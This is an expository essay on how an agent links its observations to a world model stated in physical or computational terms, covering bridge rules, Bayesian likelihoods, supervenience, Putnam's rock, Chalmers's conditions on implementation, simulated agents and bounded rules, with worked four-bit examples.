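# Translating between what an agent observes and what its world model describes

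## Evidence in one vocabulary, a world model in another

A reasoner that learns from experience compares its observations with the predictions of its theories. The comparison is easy when both are stated in the same terms. Often they are not, and the reasoner needs a rule for translating between them. Philosophers of science have studied such rules since the logical empiricists of the 1930s, and the problem has come up again in the theory of embedded agents, which studies reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

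Suppose a program inside a simulated world has the thought "I see red" and wants to know which of two hypotheses about that world the thought supports. Both hypotheses describe only machine states, which are strings of bits, and the probability of each state. Neither contains the word "red" or "I". Without a rule specifying which strings of bits amount to the program having this thought, neither hypothesis assigns the thought a probability, so the thought gives the program no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other.

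People are in much the same position, because physics describes atoms or quantum fields while experience comes as red or green. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, calls this mismatch a type error, the programmer's term for an operation on the wrong kind of data. His example is a toy agent, Cai, that sees a stream of cyan, magenta and yellow patches and tries to predict the next one. Cai believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are white, black or gray. It cannot use its beliefs about the grid to predict colours until it adds a rule such as "black tiles go with cyan, white with yellow, gray with magenta". Cai would need a rule even if the tiles in its model were cyan, magenta and yellow, because a hypothesised cyan tile is still a different thing from a perceived patch of cyan. A rule is also needed when the formats match more closely.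 An AI might decode its visual field into ones and zeros, look at its own transistors under a microscope, and find that they too have just two states, but it would still have to work out whether a positive voltage goes with a 1 or a 0.

### The formula for a fixed rule

An agent's *evidence* is whatever it takes in and updates on, such as an experience, a sensor reading or one of its own thoughts. Bensinger would include a reading of the agent's memory use, since this shows that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory. The agent's *world model* is the set of hypotheses, stated in physical or computational terms, to which it assigns probabilities. A *level of description* is a vocabulary for describing a system, and one level is higher than another if many states at the lower level correspond to one state at the higher. A physical process *realises* a thought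 if the fact that the process occurs makes it true that the thought occurs. A *bridge rule* pairs states of the world model with pieces of evidence, either with certainty or with stated probabilities.

The standard way to learn from evidence is *conditionalization*: the agent replaces its old probability for each hypothesis H by its old probability for H given the evidence E. Bayes' law supplies the number:

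P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis about machine states does not supply a likelihood for "I see red" by itself. It supplies P(s | H), the probability of each state s. The bridge rule supplies P(E | s), the probability of the evidence in that state. Together they give

P(E | H) = Σₛ P(E | s) · P(s | H)

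where the sum runs over all states. This is the ordinary law of total probability with one added assumption, that once the state is fixed, it makes no further difference to the evidence which hypothesis is true. A strict rule sets every P(E | s) to 0 or 1, and the likelihood is then simply the total probability that H gives to the states on the rule's list. A noisy rule allows values in between.

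Let each state have four bits. Under H1 all 16 states are equally likely. Under H2 the first bit is always 1 and the other three are uniform, which leaves 8 equally likely states. The program initially assigns probability 1/2 to each hypothesis.

If the states beginning 11 realise "I see red", then four of the 16 states under H1 qualify and four of the 8 under H2, so the likelihoods are 1/4 and 1/2. When the program has the thought, the probability of H2 rises from 1/2 to (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 2/3. If the states ending in 11 realise it instead, four of the 16 qualify under H1 and two of the 8 under H2. Both likelihoods are then 1/4, and the probability of H2 stays at 1/2. The table below adds two more rules.

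| Bridge rule for "I see red" | Likelihood under H1 | Likelihood under H2 | New probability of H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: states beginning 11 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Strict: states ending 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Strict: states beginning 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy: chance 0.9 in states beginning 11, 0.1 in all others | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5/8 |

The thought, the hypotheses and the starting probabilities are the same in every row. Only the rule differs, and depending on the rule, the thought raises the probability of H2, leaves it unchanged, or refutes H2. In the second row, the program still learns that its last two bits are both 1, to which it had given a probability of only 1/4. This does not help it choose between H1 and H2, because they disagree only about the first bit.

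All of this takes the rule as given. Bensinger argues that no designer can be that confident about how an agent's perceptions arise from physics, and that the agent should treat the rule as an uncertain belief, a *bridge hypothesis*. Such an agent must still apply the formula above to each rule it considers.

### Agents outside and inside their world

Many textbook models of rational agents have no visible bridge rule, because they place the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. Every hypothesis he might hold about the game therefore predicts pixels, which are also what he observes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal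 learner, works the same way. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the agent's observations and rewards, so its predictions are already in the same format as its evidence.

An *embedded agent* is a part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant call theirs Emmy and list four features of her situation: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of parts similar to those of everything else. The first and last matter most for bridge rules. Nothing in Emmy's world model is labeled "observation". Her observations are arrangements of the same parts that make up tables and rain, and she has to find an observation among those parts before it can count for or against any hypothesis.

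Demski and Garrabrant, following Caspar Oesterheld, describe this as a mismatch between mental stuff and physics stuff. One design they sketch separates what the agent knows of itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They are not sure that this is the right structure. It is not how they imagine babies learning, and its hypotheses all describe the world without taking any point of view within it, which seems to them an odd starting point for an agent inside the world.

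### Levels of description

"Red" and "a state beginning 11" can both describe the same machine at the same moment, just as "hot" and "molecules moving fast" can both describe a cup of tea. Two accounts of levels define this relation precisely enough to compare it with a bridge rule.

*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines an observable as a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. The statement distinguishes observables that share a variable. For example, if researchers in Oxford and Rome both record people's heights with a variable h that takes rational numbers as values, but one means feet and the other metres, they have the same variable but different observables. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

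Floridi and Sanders use a traffic light to show how two levels connect. The higher level describes the light by its colour (red, amber or green), and the lower level by its wavelength (a positive real number). The relation between the levels assigns each colour a band of wavelengths, and the light has that colour exactly when its wavelength falls within the band. This is a strict bridge rule, though they don't call it one, because given the wavelength, the probability of "red" is 1 inside the red band and 0 outside it. For levels that nest in this way, they require each concrete value to correspond to just one abstract value, and each abstract value to have at least one concrete counterpart.

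Noisy rules fail the requirement that a concrete value settle the abstract one, and another of their examples suggests that the noise can come from detail the model leaves out. Someone watches a chess game but can see only which column each piece stands in, not which row. To this observer, whether a move captures a piece looks like a matter of chance. If a world model recorded only the columns, and the evidence was "a piece has just been taken", the best available rule would have to give probabilities between 0 and 1, even though nothing in chess is random.

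Christian List gives a more general account in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024). He treats a level as a set of possible worlds, each fully specified in that level's terms. One level is higher than another if there is a map from the lower-level worlds onto the higher-level ones, usually with many lower-level worlds mapping to the same higher-level world. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower. The inverse image of a higher-level sentence is the set of all lower-level worlds that map to worlds where the sentence is true. A strict bridge rule for a piece of evidence amounts to such a set.

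List then shows that the collection can exist even if nobody can describe it in the lower vocabulary. Suppose there are infinitely many lower-level worlds, as there are if the universe could have started in infinitely many ways. Then there are uncountably many sets of worlds. A language such as English has only as many sentences as there are natural numbers, so nearly all of these sets have no sentence that describes them. This problem doesn't arise with four bits, because there are only 65,536 sets of states and a list can specify any of them. In real physics, though, "I see red" could depend entirely on the physical state while no finite statement in physical terms could express how. An agent would have trouble using such a rule. The counting argument doesn't settle whether the set of states in which somebody sees red has a description, because that set is hardly a random draw from all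 possible sets. Neil Dewar, Samuel Fletcher and Laurenz Hudetz have proved that a description does exist under two further conditions. List replies that the stronger condition comes close to assuming that someone can write down the bridge laws.

None of this determines which rule is correct. In their introduction to the volume, Robertson and Wilson complain that levels in this purely descriptive sense are too easy to come by, because any choice of which details to keep and which to drop yields one, even rounding off a few decimal places. "Begins with 11" and "ends with 11" are equally valid ways of grouping the sixteen states, and the formal notion of a level gives no reason to associate one rather than the other with seeing red.

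### Correspondence rules and bridge laws

The logical empiricists met an earlier version of the problem when they asked how to test a theory about unobservable things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science*, Carl Hempel's answer was that scientists combine the theory's laws with initial conditions, auxiliary hypotheses and *correspondence rules* to derive a sentence about what an observer will perceive. They then compare it with a sentence reporting what the observer perceived. The correspondence rules play the same role as P(E | s) in the formula, with deduction in place of probability.

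Ernest Nagel, in work that began in 1949, used the same kind of link to explain what it takes to reduce one theory to another, such as the theory of heat to the mechanics of molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives his two conditions. The laws of the reduced theory must follow logically from the reducing theory and some auxiliary assumptions. If the reduced theory has terms that the reducing theory lacks, *bridge laws* must connect the two vocabularies. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out the textbook version, in which each bridge law is a biconditional of the form "a thing has the higher-level property F if and only if it has the lower-level property P".

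According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel thought that a bridge law might hold because of what its words mean, because scientists have stipulated it, or as a matter of empirical fact. He held that in any reduction of interest, bridge laws are hypotheses that experiments can confirm or disconfirm. The agent's bridge rule could also hold in any of these three ways, but if it were true by meaning or by stipulation, no evidence could count against it.

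The best-known objection to Nagel is that one higher-level property can have many lower-level realisers. An octopus and a human being can presumably both feel pain, though their nervous systems are very different, so it seems hopeless to look for a single physical property coextensive with pain. This is less damaging to a bridge rule than to a bridge law, because the formula needs no single property. It adds up the probabilities of all the states in which the evidence occurs, however little they have in common, and it runs only from state to evidence. It also needs a weaker link than reduction does. A correlation that holds in every case would be enough to compute a likelihood, even though it would not show that pain is nothing over and above a physical state. The objection does show how long and irregular the list of states might be.

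### Three questions about "I see red"

The question of what the program can learn about its world from the thought "I see red" can mean three different things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

One is which states realise the experience, which is the choice between the rows of the table. Philosophers disagree about what could settle it, or whether anything does.

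Another question is what the agent may become certain of. Conditionalization raises the evidence to probability 1, so it matters what the evidence is. Even if the states beginning 11 do realise the thought, it does not follow that a program with the thought may become certain that its state begins with 11. Aristotle saw colours while believing that the brain was an organ for cooling the blood, and seeing them did not entitle him to certainty about neurons. If the program is already sure of a strict rule linking the thought to the bits, the distinction does not affect the calculation, because certainty about the thought brings certainty about the bits. If it doubts the rule, it can be certain of the thought without being certain of the bits.

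Wolfgang Schwarz resists the idea that a sentence about experience has the same content as one about electrochemical patterns. According to a reader's comment on his *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, he argues that if the two did share their content, anyone who understood both and reasoned well would notice, and in this case people would not. The commenter accepts this but notes that physical facts can make "There is a chair here" true even though the sentence is not equivalent in meaning to any statement about wood or metal. So knowing what makes a sentence true does not tell us what someone who is certain of it is certain of.

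The logical empiricists had their own version of this dispute. Phenomenalists took observation reports to describe the observer's experiences, because an observer can be certain only of how things appear. C. I. Lewis added that doubtful evidence cannot establish any probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel preferred reports of public facts, such as a pointer's position on a dial, because no one can check whether a test solution looks the same to two people. That is a good reason for scientists who have to agree on their data, but it seems weaker for a single agent working out what to believe, which must start from whatever evidence reaches it.

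The agent must still determine which being in the model it is. In an example List takes from David Lewis, two gods inhabit the same world and know every fact about it that can be stated without words like "I" and "here", but neither knows which of the two he is. List represents the missing information by pairing a world with a centre, a pointer to one individual or one place and time. The same world can be paired with many centres, so the facts about the world do not determine who and where one is.

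On his account, the centred description is therefore the lower and more detailed of the two levels, and he extends this point to first-person experience in general. If he is right, it is misleading to think of "I see red" as a high-level summary of the machine's state, because it would contain something that a complete account of the bits leaves out. The formula that sums over states assumes that each state determines how probable the evidence is. But if a state contains two programs and only one sees red, it may determine that some program sees red without determining whether I do. The four-bit example avoids this problem because each of its states contains exactly one program.

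## Which physical states count as having a given thought or experience

An agent could adopt the rule that states beginning with 11 realise "I see red" only because the rule is short and easy to calculate with. If states ending in 11 are the ones that realise the thought, the agent will shift its probabilities when it shouldn't. So something other than convenience has to make one rule correct. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what that is, and nearly all start from the claim that the physical state determines the experience.

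### Supervenience

The claim is usually that experience supervenes on the physical, as List's higher levels do on lower ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains the idea with a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. Her copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, because changing those requires changing something microscopic, but it could sell for a different price.

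If experience supervenes on the physical, there is a set of states that realise seeing red, and so a correct strict bridge rule. But supervenience does not determine which states are in the set. On the four-bit machine, it is compatible with any of the 65,536 sets of states, including the empty set, on which nobody ever sees red. It excludes only rules on which the same complete state sometimes comes with seeing red and sometimes does not. The formal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix* does not identify the states either. It requires that anything with the higher-level property F have "at least one property G" at the lower level such that everything with G has F. G might be a complete physical description of that one thing, which an agent could not use to work out whether anything else has F.

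The word "cannot" also varies in strength. Two metals cannot differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity, but only because a law of nature links the two, and that law might have been different. Almost everyone, even a dualist about mind and body, accepts that experience supervenes on the physical in this weaker sense. They disagree about whether it does so in every possible world. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience*, philosophers have also long worried that supervenience may only be a sign that one thing determines another, not the determining relation itself. An agent that wants the correct rule needs to know what explains the correlation.

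### Putnam's rock

One popular answer is that a system has a thought because it runs the right computation. To use this as a bridge rule, an agent must tell when a physical system runs a given computation. The obvious test is whether the two match step for step. *Computation in Context* (2024) calls this the simple mapping account. An automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. On this account, a physical system implements an automaton if some map pairs the system's states with the automaton's states so that the system's transitions follow the automaton's rules.

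Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that one attraction of this test is that it doesn't mention minds. Whether such a map exists doesn't depend on whether anyone looks for it. A test that depended on how people interpret the machine would have to assume thoughts in order to explain them.

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that on a test of this kind every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for automata that receive no input:

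1. Nothing shields a rock from its surroundings. Radiation and gravity from natural clocks keep acting on it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Take the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Because the rock never repeats a state, these sets do not overlap.
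3. Choose an automaton, say one that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven steps it goes ABABABA.
4. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Pair a with A and b with B.
5. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes abababa, which matches the automaton at every step.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs and any other object that never repeats a state. John Searle made a similar but less detailed argument that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

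If running the right program is enough for seeing red, then rocks see red, because some map pairs a rock's states with the program's. Putnam took this as a reason to give up the computational theory of mind. It would also undermine a bridge rule under which a thing sees red whenever such a map exists. Suppose an agent's evidence is that something in the world sees red. Under this rule, every hypothesis that includes a rock gives that evidence a probability of 1, so the evidence cannot favour any of these hypotheses over the others.

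Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is just a list drawn up to fit, rather than a real state of a rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection. Even with such a line, the objection would be awkward for a bridge rule, since the correct list of states for seeing red may itself be long and irregular.

### Chalmers's conditions on a machine with two states

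Chalmers objects that Putnam matches only the sequence of states that actually occurred. A system implements an automaton only if it would move to a state paired with whatever follows A if it were in a state paired with A. A machine with two states, A and B, and two inputs shows how much this requirement rules out. Input 1 switches the machine to the other state, and input 0 leaves it where it is. The machine starts in A and receives input 1 six times, so it goes through the sequence ABABABA.

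Putnam's map for the rock reproduces this sequence, but the rock's transitions are not reliable. If a lorry had gone past at 12:03, the shaking might have put the rock into a total state outside all seven sets. Putnam argues that a brings about b, but his argument relies on information about everything that will act on the rock during the following minute. Chalmers replies that Putnam is not entitled to this information, because the state at one step, together with the laws of nature, has to fix the next.

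The map that pairs a clock's odd ticks with A and its even ticks with B meets this condition, because the clock goes from tick to tick whatever the weather. But the clock does not implement the machine, because the map must also hold for transitions that did not occur. If the first input had been 0, the machine would have stayed in A, but the clock would still have gone on to its next tick, which the map pairs with B.

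Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind, because a clock with a dial can implement any of them. Putnam's alternating automaton has only two transitions, and both occur during the run, so a clock alone implements it. Other automata without inputs have states that a given run never reaches. A clock can implement these too if it has a dial, a part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it. Each dial setting starts a new sequence of clock states, and the map can pair those with the automaton's unused states.

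A strip of paper that records every input can be mapped to A when it has an even number of 1s and to B when it has an odd number. Adding a 1 always switches the count between even and odd, and adding a 0 never does, so this map, unlike the clock's, holds for every input the strip could have received. But the strip only records the inputs, so whoever applies the map has to count the 1s.

Chalmers proves that a system that has a dial and records its inputs implements every finite-state automaton whose outputs it reproduces. With these additions, a device that always prints zero would implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then prints zero in either case. If minds depended on automata of this kind, any two people who behaved alike and each carried a video camera and a dial would have the same mental life.

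His remedy is to require that the map preserve the machine's division into parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components. A physical system implements such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate physical region and the transitions hold for every combination of component states.

The two-state machine has only one component, so this condition excludes nothing until the machine gets another. Suppose we add a cell that at each step copies the original cell's previous state, and try to imitate the pair with two strips that both record the inputs. If the original cell's strip maps to A, then on input 0 the copying cell must change to A. If we then replace the original cell's strip with one that maps to B and leave the other strip as it was, the copying cell must change to B on the same input. But the copying cell's strip gains the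 same 0 in both cases and ends up in the same physical state, so no map can assign it the correct state both times.

A trivial implementation is still possible if every component records the states of all the components at every step. Chalmers calculates that with three components, the records triple in length at each step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps. A brain has far more than three parts, so a system that imitated one this way would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity.

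Chalmers's conditions establish whether a system implements a machine, but they can leave open which physical state corresponds to which machine state. An ordinary light switch with a button that flips it implements the two-state machine whether "up" is A and "down" is B or the other way round, because the button affects both states in the same way. A bridge rule must specify which physical state corresponds to which experience, but if two colour experiences had perfectly symmetrical roles, a map that swapped them would still meet all of his conditions. Outputs can settle which state is which, as can an input that affects A and B differently.

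### Objections to the conditions

Chalmers admits that his account still allows the ever-growing impostor as a logical possibility, and he thinks a better account would exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but does not specify what "uniform" would mean. Sprevak argues that the account is not general enough, leaves key relations unclear, and does not block the triviality arguments after all.

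The most important objection for bridge rules is to any reliance on what a system would have done. Tim Maudlin asked what would happen if somebody blocked a connection in a currently idle part of the system. This changes what the system would have done with other inputs, and so what it implements, but not what actually goes on. It is hard to believe that this could make a person's experience of red vanish. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, presses a related point against Chalmers. He claims only that over a finite stretch of time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running its program. If the sequence alone were enough for experience, this weaker claim would still imply that a rock has experiences.

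Chalmers answers that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence without being a cognitive system, because a cognitive system must be one that could have gone through a different sequence. This is plausible for cognition but less obviously true of a momentary experience, and Chalmers grants that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment.

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir (2012) raises a problem that would remain even if the rock objection were answered. Existing theories of implementation allow one physical system to run several automata at once, each sufficient for a mind. Chalmers accepts this. If a powerful computer ran two AI programs simultaneously, he would expect two minds, each belonging to a pair of system and automaton rather than to the system alone. One physical state can therefore contain several beings that fit an agent's evidence, in which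 case the agent has to decide how to count them.

Some responses to the rock argument don't rely on Chalmers's conditions. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, appeals to computational complexity. The paper strip suggests why that might help, since in that example the map did all the computation. Penalizing long maps would apply the same idea. *Computational Implementation* (2016) instead treats physical realisation as a primitive concept that needs no definition, much like "cause" or "person". Philosophers may be able to accept that, but it gives little help to an agent that has to assign a number to P(E | s).

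### Identity, function and law

If the rock can be kept out, computation is one candidate for what makes a bridge rule correct. It has two main rivals.

According to the identity theory, seeing red is a certain type of brain state, just as water is H₂O. P(E | s) is then 1 if s contains a brain in that state and 0 otherwise. This gives neuroscientists something definite to look for. It also excludes any creature whose brain is built differently, which was Putnam's original objection to the theory. Its defenders can identify the experience with one type of state in humans and another in octopuses, but then they must explain why both count as the same experience. If they answer that both states do the same job, they are adopting functionalism.

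Functionalists identify an experience with its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. The computational theory is a version of functionalism. Functionalism gives a reason to prefer one grouping of states to another, which the notion of a level alone did not. Suppose a camera sets the machine's first two bits to 11 whenever it points at something red, and those bits make the program print "red", while the last two bits only count clock ticks. Then the states beginning with 11, but not those ending in 11, have the right causal role for an experience of red.

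The formula for the likelihood assumed that P(E | s) is the same under every hypothesis. This assumption fails if thoughts are defined by their roles, because hypotheses can agree about the bits but disagree about what causes what. If another hypothesis connects the camera and the printer to the last two bits, the string 1100 realises the thought under the original hypothesis but not under the new one. A functionalist agent must either include the causal laws in its description of each state or replace P(E | s) with P(E | s, H).

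The remaining view is that the rule is a separate law of nature that physics does not imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Chalmers among those who think that zombies, which are physically identical to conscious people but have no experience, are metaphysically possible. If he is right, two worlds could be physically identical but differ in who experiences red. In Saul Kripke's image, God would have had to do more work after fixing the physics to settle who has experiences.

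An agent that accepts this must include psychophysical laws as well as physical ones in its hypotheses. It could then use its own experience to refute any hypothesis whose laws imply that nothing physically like it has experiences. But this works only if the agent's evidence is the experience itself and not merely the judgement that it is having one, because a zombie's brain would also produce the sentence "I see red".

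The law view and functionalism can agree on which physical states have which experiences. Chalmers thinks it plausible, though not obvious, that minds arise from causal organisation, and he leaves open whether the right organisation guarantees a mind by logic or only by natural law. Suppose a law attaches seeing red to exactly the organisation that a functionalist identifies with seeing red. In any world with that law, the two views give the same P(E | s) for every state, so no observation there could favour one over the other. They differ on whether the law could have been different. The identity theory and functionalism differ on which states have a given experience, which matters when the agent might be a simulation.

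### Agents in simulated worlds

The hardware of a computer can realise a simulated physics, and the simulated physics can realise a thought. One map takes each state of the computer to the simulated state it represents, and a second takes each simulated state to a thought. Applying the first and then the second gives a map from hardware to thoughts. In his chapter of Robertson and Wilson's volume, List requires maps between levels to combine this way in any system of levels. Supervenience is also transitive across levels.

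Suppose a computer with nine bits simulates the four-bit machine. Eight of the bits form two banks of four, and the ninth is a pointer that selects which bank holds the simulated state. If the simulated states beginning 11 realise "I see red", then for each pointer setting there are 4 suitable contents for the selected bank and 16 possible contents for the other. That makes 64 hardware states for each setting, or 128 of the 512 in total. No fixed pair of hardware bits determines whether the program sees red, even though the rule for simulated states depends only on their first two bits.

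Computers routinely use pointers like this, and they are a problem for Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own physical region, since the simulated first bit can sit in either bank. He suggests a two-part test. The hardware must implement some more complicated automaton under the usual conditions, and that automaton must bear a suitable mathematical relation to the simpler one. This seems right, but the test then depends heavily on what counts as "suitable". If any map were allowed, the paper strip would pass again.

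With uncertain rules, the probability of the evidence in a hardware state w is

P(E | w) = Σₛ P(E | s) · P(s | w)

where s now ranges over simulated states. The formula assumes that once the simulated state is given, the hardware makes no further difference to the thought. A functionalist will accept this as long as the hardware really implements the simulated physics. A computer that merely replays stored frames from an earlier simulation doesn't, because nothing in it would respond if a frame were different.

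An identity theorist will reject the assumption. A computer has transistors whose states represent neurons, but it has no neurons, and on this view the representation is not enough. So P(E | w) is 0 for every hardware state, and an agent that is certain of the identity theory and certain that it sees red must also be certain that it is not a simulation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from seeing red, which is a reason not to be certain of the theory. For a functionalist agent, seeing red is equally likely in a simulated brain and a biological one, so it is not evidence for either, at least before the agent considers how many copies of itself would exist under each hypothesis. On the law view, the answer depends on whether the laws refer to neurons or to organisation.

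It can also be unclear which level a thought belongs to. In Searle's Chinese room, a person carries out a program by hand, using marks on paper. Chalmers distinguishes two organisations, one in the person's brain and one among the marks, and would expect each to have a separate mind. On this view, a bridge rule that assigned the program's thoughts to the person's neurons would be wrong.

Chalmers also considers a principle that might pick out the level in general. On this principle, if a system runs two automata that both account for its behaviour, and one implements the other, the system's mental properties come only from the implemented one. But any two finite-state automata with the same outputs for the same inputs also implement a common simpler one. If minds depended on such automata, the principle would therefore give any two systems that behave alike the same mind. Chalmers concludes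 that one must either give up the principle or stop using automata without parts as the basis of the mind.

### When the rule has only bounds

Someone who knows what makes a rule correct may still be unable to write it out. *Bridge and Bound* (Szałas, 2025) gives the example of a "safe situation" on the road. A dry surface and a low speed might be sufficient for safety. A slippery surface and a high speed might be sufficient for danger, so safety requires avoiding that combination. Many situations fall in between, and listing all the conditions that would settle them is practically impossible.

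An agent may not know exactly which physical states count as having the thought "I see red." Suppose it knows only that a state beginning with 111 is sufficient for the thought and that a state beginning with 1 is necessary. The correct set then contains the two states that begin with 111 and any number of the six other states that begin with 1. Under H1, where all 16 states are equally likely, the likelihood of the thought is between 1/8 and 1/2. Under H2, where the first bit is always 1, it is between 1/4 and 1.

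The same set of states is correct under both hypotheses, and whatever that set is, H2 gives it exactly twice the probability that H1 does. The new probability of H2 is therefore exactly 2/3. If the agent treated the likelihood ranges as independent, it could conclude only that this probability is between 1/3 and 8/9. The agent should therefore compute the new probability under each admissible rule and compare the results, rather than bound each likelihood separately.

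Sometimes the agent can't tell whether the thought is evidence for or against H2. If 1111 is sufficient for the thought and ending in 11 is necessary, the new probability of H2 can be anywhere from 2/5 to 2/3, depending on which admissible rule the agent uses.

Szałas develops the idea for whole theories. He starts with a source theory S in a detailed vocabulary and a bridging theory B that connects it to more abstract terms. He then asks how much of S survives once the detailed terms V are gone. In general the answer is a pair of abstract theories with S between them:

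Lower bound: ∀V (B → S)

Upper bound: ∃V (B ∧ S)

Here ∀V means the formula holds for every assignment of true and false to the detailed terms, and ∃V means it holds for at least one. Given B, the lower bound is the weakest abstract theory that implies S, and the upper bound is the strongest abstract theory that S implies.

One of his examples is about someone who, when in the mood, buys one or both of two computer games, and who plays and enjoys whatever they buy. The bridging theory introduces the word "game" with the rule that buying either of the two implies having a game. The upper bound is that if the person is in the mood, they have a game and they play and enjoy it. The lower bound is that the person is not in the mood and either has no game or plays and enjoys one. The bounds differ because the rule does not also state that having a game implies buying one of these two. Someone could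 therefore have a game without having bought either, so having a game does not imply enjoying anything.

If the bridging theory instead makes having a game equivalent to having bought one of the two, the bounds coincide. In both, the mood leads to a game, and a game leads to play and enjoyment. Szałas proves that this happens whenever the bridging theory defines each new term by an equivalence and the defining expressions cover every occurrence of the terms being eliminated. A strict bridge rule is an equivalence of this kind. Someone who knows only that certain states are sufficient for an experience knows one direction of the equivalence.

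### When experiences do not predict experiences

A rule can pair every physical state with the right experience without letting an agent predict its next experience from its present one. In Robertson and Wilson's volume, List uses Jeremy Butterfield's term to note that lower-level and higher-level dynamics need not "mesh".

There is an exact test for systems that move at random. A *Markov chain* moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. It is *lumpable* with respect to a grouping of its states if, for any groups B and C, every state in B has the same total probability of moving into C. In symbols, the sum Σⱼ pᵢⱼ over all states j in C is the same for every state i in B, where pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from i to j. The groups then form a Markov chain of their own, because the probability of moving to each group depends only on the present group,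 not on the particular state within it.

Two hypothetical systems have the same three states. States 1 and 2 realise seeing red, and state 3 realises seeing green. In the first system, the states always cycle in the order 1, 2, 3. In the second, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 3 with probability 1/3 and to the other with probability 2/3, while state 3 always leads to state 1.

| Present state | Experience | Chance of green next, fixed cycle | Chance of green next, random system |
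|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | red | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | green | 0 | 0 |

The random system is lumpable. An agent in it that sees red should expect green next with probability 1/3, and learning whether it is in state 1 or state 2 would not change that probability. The fixed cycle is not lumpable. An agent that knows only that it sees red, and not when it last saw green, should expect green next with probability 1/2, even though the cycle is deterministic. List observes that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

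The agent in the cycle can predict better if it keeps its probabilities for the underlying states instead of reducing them to a single label. If it saw green and then red, it must be in state 1 and will see red again. If it saw two reds in a row, it must be in state 2 and will see green next. An agent that keeps only the label has the same bridge rule but can't use its memory to predict perfectly.

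For a functionalist, lumpability also bears on whether the rule is correct. Chalmers requires that all physical states paired with a given formal state lead to states paired with the same successor, which is lumpability with every probability equal to 0 or 1. In the fixed cycle, state 1 leads to red and state 2 leads to green, so the cycle does not implement any automaton whose only two states are "red" and "green". If seeing red were just being in one of the states of such an automaton, nothing in the cycle would see red. An identity theorist or someone who believes in psychophysical laws could still put states 1 and 2 on the list, because neither view requires experiences to follow one another by rules of their own.

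## What an agent should update on when it has an experience

An agent could have a complete list of the physical states that realise "I see red" and still not know how to update its beliefs when it sees red, because it also has to know which proposition to conditionalize on. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who began working on this question in 2005, argues that the obvious candidates all fail.

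### Looking into a bucket

Schwarz (2006), in *What do we learn from experience?*, imagines someone who wonders whether a bucket is empty, looks inside and sees water. Looking need not make this person certain that the bucket contains water. If they took seriously the possibility that it contained XYZ, a liquid that looks exactly like water but has a different chemical composition, or that the whole bucket was a perfect hologram, looking would rule out neither. Someone convinced that their glasses make zebras look like buckets of water, and buckets of water look like zebras, should even take the sight of a bucket of water as evidence of a zebra.

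An agent that became certain about its surroundings would also move some probabilities in the wrong direction. In a blog post with the same title, Schwarz asks what he updates on when he looks out of the window and sees snow. If he became certain that snowy stuff was falling from the sky, he would have to lower his probability that somebody was faking the snow. But a good fake would produce the same experience, so the experience should raise that probability, if only slightly.

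After the person looks into the bucket, the possibilities that remain are those in which they have this very experience. So perhaps they become certain only that they are having an experience of this kind, and infer things about the water from assumptions about what usually causes such experiences. Schwarz likes this view, but it leads to a dilemma about what "an experience of this kind" means.

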